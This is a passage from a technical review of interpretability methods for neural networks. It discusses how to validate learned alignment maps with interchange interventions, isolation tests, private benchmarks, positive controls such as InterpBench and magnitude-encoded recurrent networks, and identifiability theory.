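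Since $\phi$ is invertible, $h'' = h_b$. This holds for any invertible map on any network, even a useless map on an untrained network. For the same reason, swapping left equality and then right equality gives the same activation as the opposite order, so passing either check is not evidence that the map is useful.

Undoing the swap at a later layer is more informative, because the network's own computation comes between the two steps. Suppose separate searches have found left equality at two layers, with maps $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and let $f$ be the frozen computation that leads from the first layer to the second. We swap left equality at the first layer, which gives $h_1'$, let the network run to the second layer, and restore the base's value there:

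$$\phi_2(h_2'') = m_2 \odot \phi_2\big(f(h_b)\big) + (1-m_2) \odot \phi_2\big(f(h_1')\big)$$

This equals $\phi_2(f(h_b))$ only if the first swap left all the other coordinates at the second layer unchanged. That depends on whether $f$ carries a change in the first map's variable into the second map's variable and nowhere else, which algebra doesn't guarantee. We have no particular reason to expect this pattern from a false map that pushes the activation to an unusual point.

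The two maps need to be trained separately. Sutter and colleagues' theorem also covers interventions whose source run was itself altered, so two flexible maps trained together on such cases could adapt to each other. A failure is also ambiguous, because the network may already have used left equality to compute part of its answer by the second layer, when restoring the variable would be too late. A less demanding check avoids this problem by testing whether the swap at the first layer moves the variable's coordinates at the second layer to the source's values.

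### Leaving other variables alone

Isolation means that changing one variable leaves the others as they were. A test that measures only one output can miss a failure of isolation. If the base is about Paris, the source is about Tokyo and the prompt asks for the continent, copying Tokyo's whole activation gives the right answer, "Asia", but it would also change the answers about country and language.

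The 2024 benchmark RAVEL tests this with prompts about the country, continent and language of cities. An intervention on the continent should change the answer to a continent question but not the answer to a language question. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives average scores across the layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Copying the whole activation scores 53% for continent and 47% for both country and language, while DAS with a rotation scores 75% for continent, 58% for country and 63% for language.

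Even a perfect map might not reach 100% here, because the three attributes depend on each other. Changing only the country from France to Japan, for example, produces a Japanese city in Europe. A network that infers the continent from the country need not represent the two separately, so a low score may mean that the algorithm divides the variables incorrectly.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured isolation inside the network instead. They altered activations of the language model BERT to change the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject, which determines the verb form. The intervention was supposed to preserve the number of another noun just before the verb, such as "keys" in "the boy with the keys". They then tested the altered activations with probes trained on separate sentences in which the two nouns'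 numbers were independent.

Their first measure, completeness, is the agreement between the probe's reading and the intended new value. The second, which they call selectivity, is how little the reading of the other variable changes. It is a measure of isolation and has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's selectivity. For a property with two values, let $p$ be the probability the probe gives to "plural" before the intervention and $\hat p$ the probability afterwards. The isolation score is

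$$1 - \frac{|\hat{p} - p|}{\max(p,\ 1-p)}$$

If the probability that the other noun is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. If the probe also gives the subject's intended number a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean called reliability, which is 0.82 here. Reliability is low whenever either score is low, so an intervention that does nothing can't score well through perfect isolation alone.

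| Intervention in BERT's final layer | Completeness | Isolation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets a new value (AlterRep) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Non-linear, sets a new value (three methods) | 0.73–0.89 | 0.37–0.40 | 0.51–0.55 |
| Linear, removes the value (two methods) | 0.30–0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43–0.46 |

The non-linear methods adjust the activation by following the gradient of a flexible probe. In the final layer, they damaged the other variable much more than the linear method did. But they were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and the linear method was the most reliable only in layers 10 to 12. So expressive interventions don't always have worse isolation, and researchers need to measure isolation at the layer where they intervene.

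None of these methods is an interchange intervention, but the same probes could check an alignment map. For example, they would expose the false equality map in the four-input network. The swap should change only the equality variable and leave the first input bit at 0, but it moves the activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0), where a linear probe for the first bit would output 1. The map controls the answer by overwriting the bit that the network actually uses.

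Probes train on ordinary activations, so they may misread unusual ones. Canby and colleagues suggest this could explain why methods that remove a value score poorly, since no sentence has a subject without grammatical number. It is therefore best to also check isolation through the network's answers to other questions, as RAVEL does.

### Scores on private test sets

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) applies some of these tests to maps that other researchers submit. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task used the benchmark. Participants in its variable track uploaded a trained map, its inverse and a list of the coordinates that stand for the variable. The organizers then ran the swaps on test examples that participants couldn't see.

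One team entered, with two extensions of DAS. The simpler one passes the rotated features through a function that squashes large values. The other adds a small neural network that mixes the features only during training. The table gives IIA for Llama 3.1 8B as an average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. For comparison, it includes results from Muratore and Mathis's paper for a random subspace and their linear method.

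| Method | Continent | Country | Language | Answer label | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | – | – | – | 16 (31) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| Whole activation | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 35 (45) |
| DAS, rotation | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 54 (65) |
| DAS, squashing function | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) | – | – | 53 (65) |
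| DAS, neural network in training | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) | 95 (100) | 81 (94) | – |
| Muratore and Mathis, linear | – | – | – | 98 (100) | 80 (91) | 52 (64) |

The new methods gain 8 to 12 points on RAVEL, 1 to 4 on the multiple-choice variables, and nothing on the carry. Where both have scores, adding the neural network to the squashing function makes almost no difference. Muratore and Mathis do about as well on the multiple-choice variables with a linear map, partly because they train on more prompts. The small gains there therefore aren't good evidence of non-linear variables. The RAVEL gains are stronger evidence for them, and Muratore and Mathis's method does worse than ordinary DAS on that benchmark.

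Private test data prevent participants from adjusting a map until it suits the test. But a private set drawn like the public one contains the same kinds of prompts, so it doesn't test the map on categories kept out of training. MIB's indirect object task goes further, because its private set uses names and objects that are missing from the public training and test data. It would have repeated the separate-names test on submitted maps, but nobody entered a map for that task. Arad and colleagues say the field needs more controls to establish whether a flexible map has isolated a concept in the model or learned it by itself. One such control would be to ask participants for a second map, trained the same way on an untrained copy of the model.

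### Why a failure can mislead

A map may fail on new inputs because it was trained on too few examples. Muratore and Mathis measured this effect at one layer of Gemma-2 2B. IIA was 89.87% when they drew sources from the benchmark's separate set of sources, 84.24% when they drew them from the 108 prompts that already served as bases, and 90.84% when the method could use all 383 suitable prompts. A narrow choice of sources could therefore cause a gap of five or six points on held-out data by itself.

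Researchers can check for this by adding training names or templates in steps and plotting IIA on the held-out ones. If the curve is still rising at the end, more training data might fix the failure. Researchers can also compare the result with a trained network. Sutter and colleagues' maps had the same number of names to learn from on both Pythia networks, and only the map on the untrained network failed. More names might have let that map succeed too, but needing many more examples would still be a difference between the networks, which codelength measures.

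### Why a pass can mislead

Sutter and colleagues found that parasite features also pass ordinary held-out tests, even with unfamiliar vocabulary, possibly because both directions that a parasite joins are general. Isolation is a more promising test. If swapping the false gender variable makes a verb plural, a probe for the subject's number might show that the swap changed that too.

A more basic objection is that agreement on any finite set of inputs does not guarantee agreement on the next one. Suppose a network takes two bits, copies the first to an internal neuron, and outputs that neuron's value, and a researcher tests it only on the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1. An algorithm that copies the second bit to its intermediate variable agrees with the network on both inputs. It also agrees after every intervention on that variable, because both then output the intermediate value. But the algorithm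 is wrong about which bit sets the neuron, and on the input 1, 0 it outputs 0 while the network outputs 1.

Adding 1, 0 to the tests removes this mistake but not the general problem. For any finite list of tested inputs, we can define a second network that matches the first on all of them, under every intervention tested, but differs on some other input. The algorithm also fails as an explanation, since it was already wrong about the cause on 0, 0 and 1, 1, where all of its predictions were right. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related formal point that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without that agreement determining where each variable is represented.

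One reply is that every experiment has this limit, so a claim should state the inputs and interventions it covers. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) does this by defining an abstraction relative to a set of environments and a set of interventions. For the toy network, the accurate claim would be that the algorithm predicts the output whenever the two bits are equal. This does not support the claim that the second bit causes the output.

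Random sampling gives a partial guarantee within the stated range. If 10,000 independently drawn pairs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate among all such pairs is below about 0.03%. This bound doesn't apply to pairs of a different kind. The best tests for those separate features that occurred together in training, as the input 1, 0 does. Such tests are more useful than thousands more examples in which the two bits are equal.

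Researchers can also use the failures to find out where an explanation applies. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs so that swapping the variable's value between members of a group has the effect the algorithm predicts, then training a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups. Failed swaps can then help researchers improve the algorithm, rather than only lowering its average score. The classifier also needs held-out tests, because it can be wrong about inputs unlike those it was trained on.

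## Do the controls accept a variable that is really there?

A rule that rejects every non-linear map also rejects any variable that a network really does store non-linearly. The rule still does well on untrained networks and nonsense tasks, because it prevents researchers from mistaking what a non-linear map computes for a variable in the network.

A control can fail in two ways. It can accept a variable that the network doesn't have (a false acceptance) or reject one that it does have (a false rejection). Untrained networks and control tasks reveal only false acceptances. To find false rejections, researchers need positive controls, which are networks already known to contain the variable. Sutter and colleagues used actual number agreement as a positive control when they tested for parasite features, although they had good reason to expect that variable in the network but no proof that it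 was there.

The likelihood ratio depends on both error rates. Suppose a control accepts 5% of maps when the variable is absent. If it accepts 90% of real variables, an acceptance multiplies the odds that the variable is there by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and a rejection divides them by about 9.5. If it accepts only 10% of real variables, an acceptance doubles the odds and a rejection barely changes them.

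A few successes are weak evidence that a control's false-rejection rate is low. If a control accepts all of ten positive cases, the rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). If it accepts all of thirty, that limit falls to about 10%.

### Building a variable into a network

The most direct method is to write the weights by hand, as in the pencil-and-paper equality network. A compiler called Tracr turns short programs into transformer weights. Unlike in trained networks, most of the weights and activations in the compiled networks are zero, and each feature has its own directions. A search over individual neurons would succeed on them, so they are a poor test of more flexible maps.

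Researchers could make the test harder by rotating a hand-written activation and undoing the rotation in the next layer's weights. The network's outputs stay the same, and the correct map is known. A fixed RevNet could hide the variable non-linearly in the same way, as long as its inverse is made part of the later layers.

Another method is interchange intervention training, which reverses DAS: the researcher fixes the map and trains the network until swaps give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that this isn't enough, because parts of the network outside the intended algorithm still affected the output. They added a strictness loss,

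$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{(x_b,\,x_s)} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \text{output after swapping an unmapped part}\big)$$

where $y_b$ is the correct output for the base. This penalizes the network whenever swapping a part that stands for no variable changes the answer.

Without the strictness term, the method would be circular, because it would use a high IIA to certify a variable even though a high IIA can occur without one. Strictness adds evidence about ordinary runs, because if a part can take its value from any other input without changing the answer, the answer doesn't depend on that part alone. A backup route that needs two unmapped parts to change together could still go undetected, since the loss swaps one part at a time.

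The benchmark has 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on indirect object identification. Gupta and colleagues trained them until both IIA and its strict counterpart reached 100% on validation data. Their weights are much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's weights are.

These networks also show how a test can cause a false rejection. Gupta and colleagues found that replacing an unmapped part's activation with its average didn't change the output, as intended, but replacing it with zeros often did. They acknowledge that the built-in algorithm may not fully describe how the networks work, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A control based on zeroing might therefore reject these networks for the wrong reason.

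The networks' gradients were also very small, possibly because they were trained to 100% on both scores. Gupta and colleagues think this may explain why two gradient-based methods for finding the relevant parts did badly. DAS relies on gradients too, so if it fails on one of these networks, the cause could be how researchers built the network.

InterpBench contains no non-linear positive cases. Each variable occupies whole attention heads or MLPs, so finding it doesn't require a learned map. Gupta and colleagues leave tests of DAS to future work. One could extend their method by freezing a random RevNet as the map and training the network to respond correctly to swaps through it. Training might also produce a linear version of the variable, so one would then need to check that no rotation works equally well.

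A good calibration set needs negative cases that are as realistic as the positive ones. Sun and Toneva built a suitable set for a related purpose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). They wrote six transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four by sorting the list and two by looking for duplicates. They made 100 variants of each using Gupta and colleagues' method.

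Their test compares the representations of two networks and uses a scale from 0 to 1 to score whether they share an algorithm. Variants of the same algorithm scored high, and scores averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups. The same 600 networks could calibrate an alignment search. Testing each network against all six algorithms would give 600 positive cases and 3,000 negative ones, on networks that all do the same task. Some wrong algorithms would share a real variable with the right one, such as the sorted list, so each variable would have to be scored separately.

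### Testing the measures on simulated systems

Méloux and colleagues took most of their positive cases from outside machine learning, though one system is a Tracr transformer. The others include predators and prey, a gene network, logic circuits, the 6502 microprocessor, and a gas of simulated particles, whose correct high-level explanation is a gas law. They wrote the map from low-level states to high-level variables by hand and used the deliberately broken explanations as negative cases. They required an error measure, scaled from 0 to 1, to be at most 0.10 for valid explanations and at least 0.15 for invalid ones.

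Testing on valid cases revealed failures that testing on negative cases alone would have missed. Several measures based on information theory or input sensitivity assigned high errors to correct explanations because they responded to causally irrelevant details.

Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error (CAE):

$$\text{CAE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[D\big(\text{explanation's output},\ \text{system's output in high-level terms}\big)\Big]$$

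The average is over interventions that set one or more variables in both models, and $D$ measures disagreement. Some interventions also randomize the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. CAE detected all six errors in a set of small, designed examples, while IIA detected two. Without the randomization, CAE missed the first two of the six.

The IIA results need some care. Applying ordinary interchange interventions to the six examples by hand gives a different pattern:

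| Error in the explanation | Interchange interventions, by hand | Reported for IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Omits a resource that affects the output | Miss it | Missed |
| 2. Omits a backup route that is normally silent | Miss it | Missed |
| 3. Gives the intermediate variable the wrong value | Miss it | Missed |
| 4. Makes the output depend on an irrelevant variable | Detect it | Detected |
| 5. Has the wrong rule for a value that no input produces | Miss it | Detected |
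| 6. Ignores the intermediate variable's effect on the output | Detect it | Missed |

In the sixth example, the system computes $m = 2x + 1$ and then $y = 1.5m + 0.5$, but the explanation computes the output directly as $y = 3x + 2$. With a base of $x = 0$ and a source of $x = 1$, copying $m$ from the source gives $m = 3$ and $y = 5$. The explanation predicts $y = 2$, so the swap exposes the error. The reported miss therefore probably comes from how Méloux and colleagues implemented IIA or added noise, and their count of two out of six isn't a reliable guide to IIA in neural networks.

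The third example shows that a miss isn't always a mistake. The system computes $m = 2x$ and $z = m + 3$, and the explanation has $m = 3x$ and $z = \tfrac{2}{3}m + 3$. Copying $m$ from any source gives $2x_s + 3$ in both. CAE detects the difference because it sets $m$ to the same number in each. With $m = 6$, the system outputs 9 and the explanation outputs 7. But the two variables differ only in their units. An alignment map doesn't fix a variable's units, so accepting this explanation would be reasonable in a DAS experiment.

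The backup route is a more serious problem. Its output is true if $m$ is true or if two unmapped variables, $a$ and $b$, differ, which they never do in ordinary runs. Randomizing $a$ and $b$ reveals this route, which swapping $m$ can't do. But randomizing them can also raise the error of a correct explanation, as it did in the fifth example, where it also made the two versions harder to tell apart. In a neural network, random values could easily produce activations that no input does, so copying values from other inputs seems safer.

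Only two of the main benchmark systems have unmapped parts, so most of the evidence for randomization comes from the small examples. Because Méloux and colleagues wrote every map by hand, the benchmark also doesn't test whether a measure can detect a map that has learned the task itself. They acknowledge that CAE doesn't prevent such maps.

### A network that stores symbols by magnitude

The best positive case for non-linear variables comes from Csordás and colleagues' list-repeating recurrent networks, which nobody designed to have them. Each list contains up to nine symbols from a set of 30. The network must store the whole list in a state of $N$ numbers and then repeat it, receiving each symbol it outputs as its next input. Giving every combination of symbol and position its own direction would take 270 directions, which are hard to fit into the state when $N$ is 64.

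Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position has its own linear subspace, and then that each pair of neighbouring symbols does. Neither guess worked for the smallest networks. They then looked at the gates, which control how much of each new symbol enters the state. In the small networks, all the gates gradually closed together, so later symbols entered at a smaller scale, which suggested that magnitude encodes position.

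An example with a single number shows how this works. Let symbol A be 1 and B be −1, and multiply each successive symbol by a further 0.4, the factor in Csordás and colleagues' toy model. The list A, B, A becomes 1 − 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.76. The sum is positive, so the first symbol is A, because the later terms are too small to change the sign. Subtracting 1 to remove that A leaves −0.24, so the second symbol is B. Adding 0.4 to remove the B leaves 0.16, so the third is A.

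Suppose the source is B, A, B, stored as −0.76, and we want to copy only its second symbol. A linear map of one number can only rescale it, so a swap copies either the whole list or nothing. Adding 0.4 × (1 − (−1)) = 0.8 to the base instead gives 1.56, which decodes correctly as A, A, A. Writing a symbol therefore takes only addition, and only reading it is non-linear, because one has to remove the earlier symbols first.

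Csordás and colleagues' intervention for a full network has the same form:

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\,\gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b$$

Here $j$ is the position and $e$ is a trained vector for each symbol. The scale $s_j$ depends on four trained lists of $N$ numbers, $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$. The table gives the percentage of interventions after which the network repeated the entire altered list correctly:

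| Size of state, $N$ | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Linear, one subspace per neighbouring pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Magnitude | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The second row is the fairer comparison with the third, because both change one symbol at a time, while the first row changes about half of the symbols at once. At $N = 64$, the magnitude intervention has 2,176 trained numbers, not many more than the 2,016 degrees of freedom in a rotation.

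The intervention passed two checks. Fixing $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which removes the exponential decay, cut accuracy to 21%. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks that didn't receive their own outputs while repeating the list, and so couldn't remove one symbol at a time. At $N = 64$, the pair-based linear intervention scored 95% on these networks and the magnitude intervention only 41%. The original networks showed the reverse pattern, so neither intervention succeeds on every network of that size.

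The results for large networks are less reassuring. At $N = 1{,}024$, the gates close sharply, one group of numbers after another, which gives each position its own subspace. The magnitude intervention still scored 94%. It has a separate scale for each number in the state and can use these scales to imitate the gates. A high score for the magnitude intervention is therefore not enough to show that a network uses magnitude, and the linear interventions must also fail.

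Csordás and colleagues report neither a random-initialization control nor a control task. Their intervention takes the old and new symbols from the researcher's record of the inputs, not from the activations, so it tests only whether one can write a symbol into the state. The evidence that one can read symbols from the state comes from a separate probe that removes them in order, which recovered 97% of the lists at $N = 64$. A general-purpose multilayer probe recovered only 4%. A flexible non-linear map can therefore miss the variable, and rejecting the variable because such a search failed would have been a mistake here.

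### Why a fixed form is safer

A generic invertible network can respond to the whole list, so it could treat every list as a separate case. The magnitude intervention can't do this, because it always adds the same vector for a given position, old symbol and new symbol. In a list of nine, that vector has to work for all $30^8$ (about 656 billion) combinations of the other eight symbols.

The form also limits what the intervention could learn in a control task. Suppose the task requires that writing symbol $x$ makes the network output a different symbol, $\pi(x)$, where $\pi$ is an arbitrary reshuffling of the 30 symbols. Let $v_x$ be the vector by which the network really stores $x$. The trained vectors $e$ would have to satisfy

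$$e_x - e_y = v_{\pi(x)} - v_y \qquad \text{for all } x \ne y$$

With three or more symbols, this forces $v_{\pi(x)} - v_x$ to be the same for every $x$. These differences add up to zero around any cycle of the reshuffling, so each must be zero, and the reshuffling must leave every symbol where it was. A real network tolerates some error, so the control might score above zero, but exact success is impossible. This protection comes from using one table of vectors for both old and new symbols. With a separate table for each, the intervention could learn any reshuffling.

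One objection is that Csordás and colleagues reached the magnitude hypothesis after two others had failed, and a researcher who tries enough forms will eventually find one that fits. The objection is weaker here because they got the form from examining the gates before testing it with any intervention, and the networks without feedback were a fair test of it. Other studies should likewise report how many forms they tried and where each came from.

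### The search for a case in language models

In August 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that nobody knew of a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. Their closest candidate was in a small model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which at first seemed to represent the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found a linear representation by testing whether each piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A piece's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is, and a linear readout can't compute the colour from those two facts. A variable can thus appear non-linear because the network stores a slightly different one.

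The lack of examples is weak evidence that none exist, because few researchers have looked. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of earlier work assumes linearity to justify linear tools. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the claim that all features are linear "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it says linear directions can approximate some human-interpretable features.

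*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) may since have provided a counterexample. It reports that a trained non-linear intervention changed the behaviour of two models more effectively than the same intervention restricted to a linear map. But as with ROME's edits to facts, a more effective edit isn't necessarily evidence of a stored variable. Until a natural case is well established, researchers will have to plant non-linear variables in language models to measure false rejections.

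### Can theory identify the right map?

Identifiability theory studies when data and assumptions determine a representation, and which differences they leave undetermined. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* applies it to alignments that give each variable its own block of coordinates. The paper proves that a correct alignment is certain to stay correct under any invertible transformation within each block, followed by any reordering of the coordinates, as long as one tracks where each block went. Any other change of coordinates breaks at least one possible alignment.

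An example with two bits shows what goes wrong when blocks mix. Suppose each bit is its own variable, and we replace the first with a bit that is 1 when the two differ. In the original coordinates, setting the first bit of (1, 1) to 0 gives (0, 1). In the new coordinates, the same intervention changes (0, 1) to (1, 1). In general, the intervention now copies the second coordinate into the first instead of setting the first to a fixed value, and reading the original first variable requires both coordinates.

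This suggests a check on learned maps. If two searches with different random seeds have found the same variable, their blocks should agree, even if their individual coordinates don't. Researchers could hold the first map's block fixed, vary everything else, and see whether the second map's block changes.

A change in the raw coordinates wouldn't prove that either map is wrong. Suppose a variable is 1 when two bits differ, and a new map flips both bits whenever a bit from another block is 1. The new map mixes the blocks, but the variable keeps its value because flipping both bits doesn't change whether they differ. So it is better to compare the values the two maps assign to the variable than their raw coordinates.

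The theorem assumes that the network is deterministic, that interventions replace whole blocks, and that the researcher already has the blocks and an exact alignment. Real networks can meet the first two assumptions, since a frozen network gives fixed output probabilities and the researcher chooses what to swap. But researchers run a search to find the blocks and the alignment, so they can't use the theorem to tell whether a map with a high IIA is correct.

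Other results recover blocks from data under stronger assumptions. One such assumption is that the output is a sum of functions, one for each block. Transformers don't generally satisfy this, because their normalization steps divide the activation by its overall size, which makes the effect of one block depend on the others.

The paper's experiment used artificial data with this additive structure and autoencoders (networks that compress and reconstruct their input) designed to match it. The researchers trained a reference model and ten others, then kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data accurately enough. Edits to a variable in the reference model transferred well to all four, with a normalized squared error of at most 0.012. The researchers needed examples labelled with the variables' true values to find the blocks.
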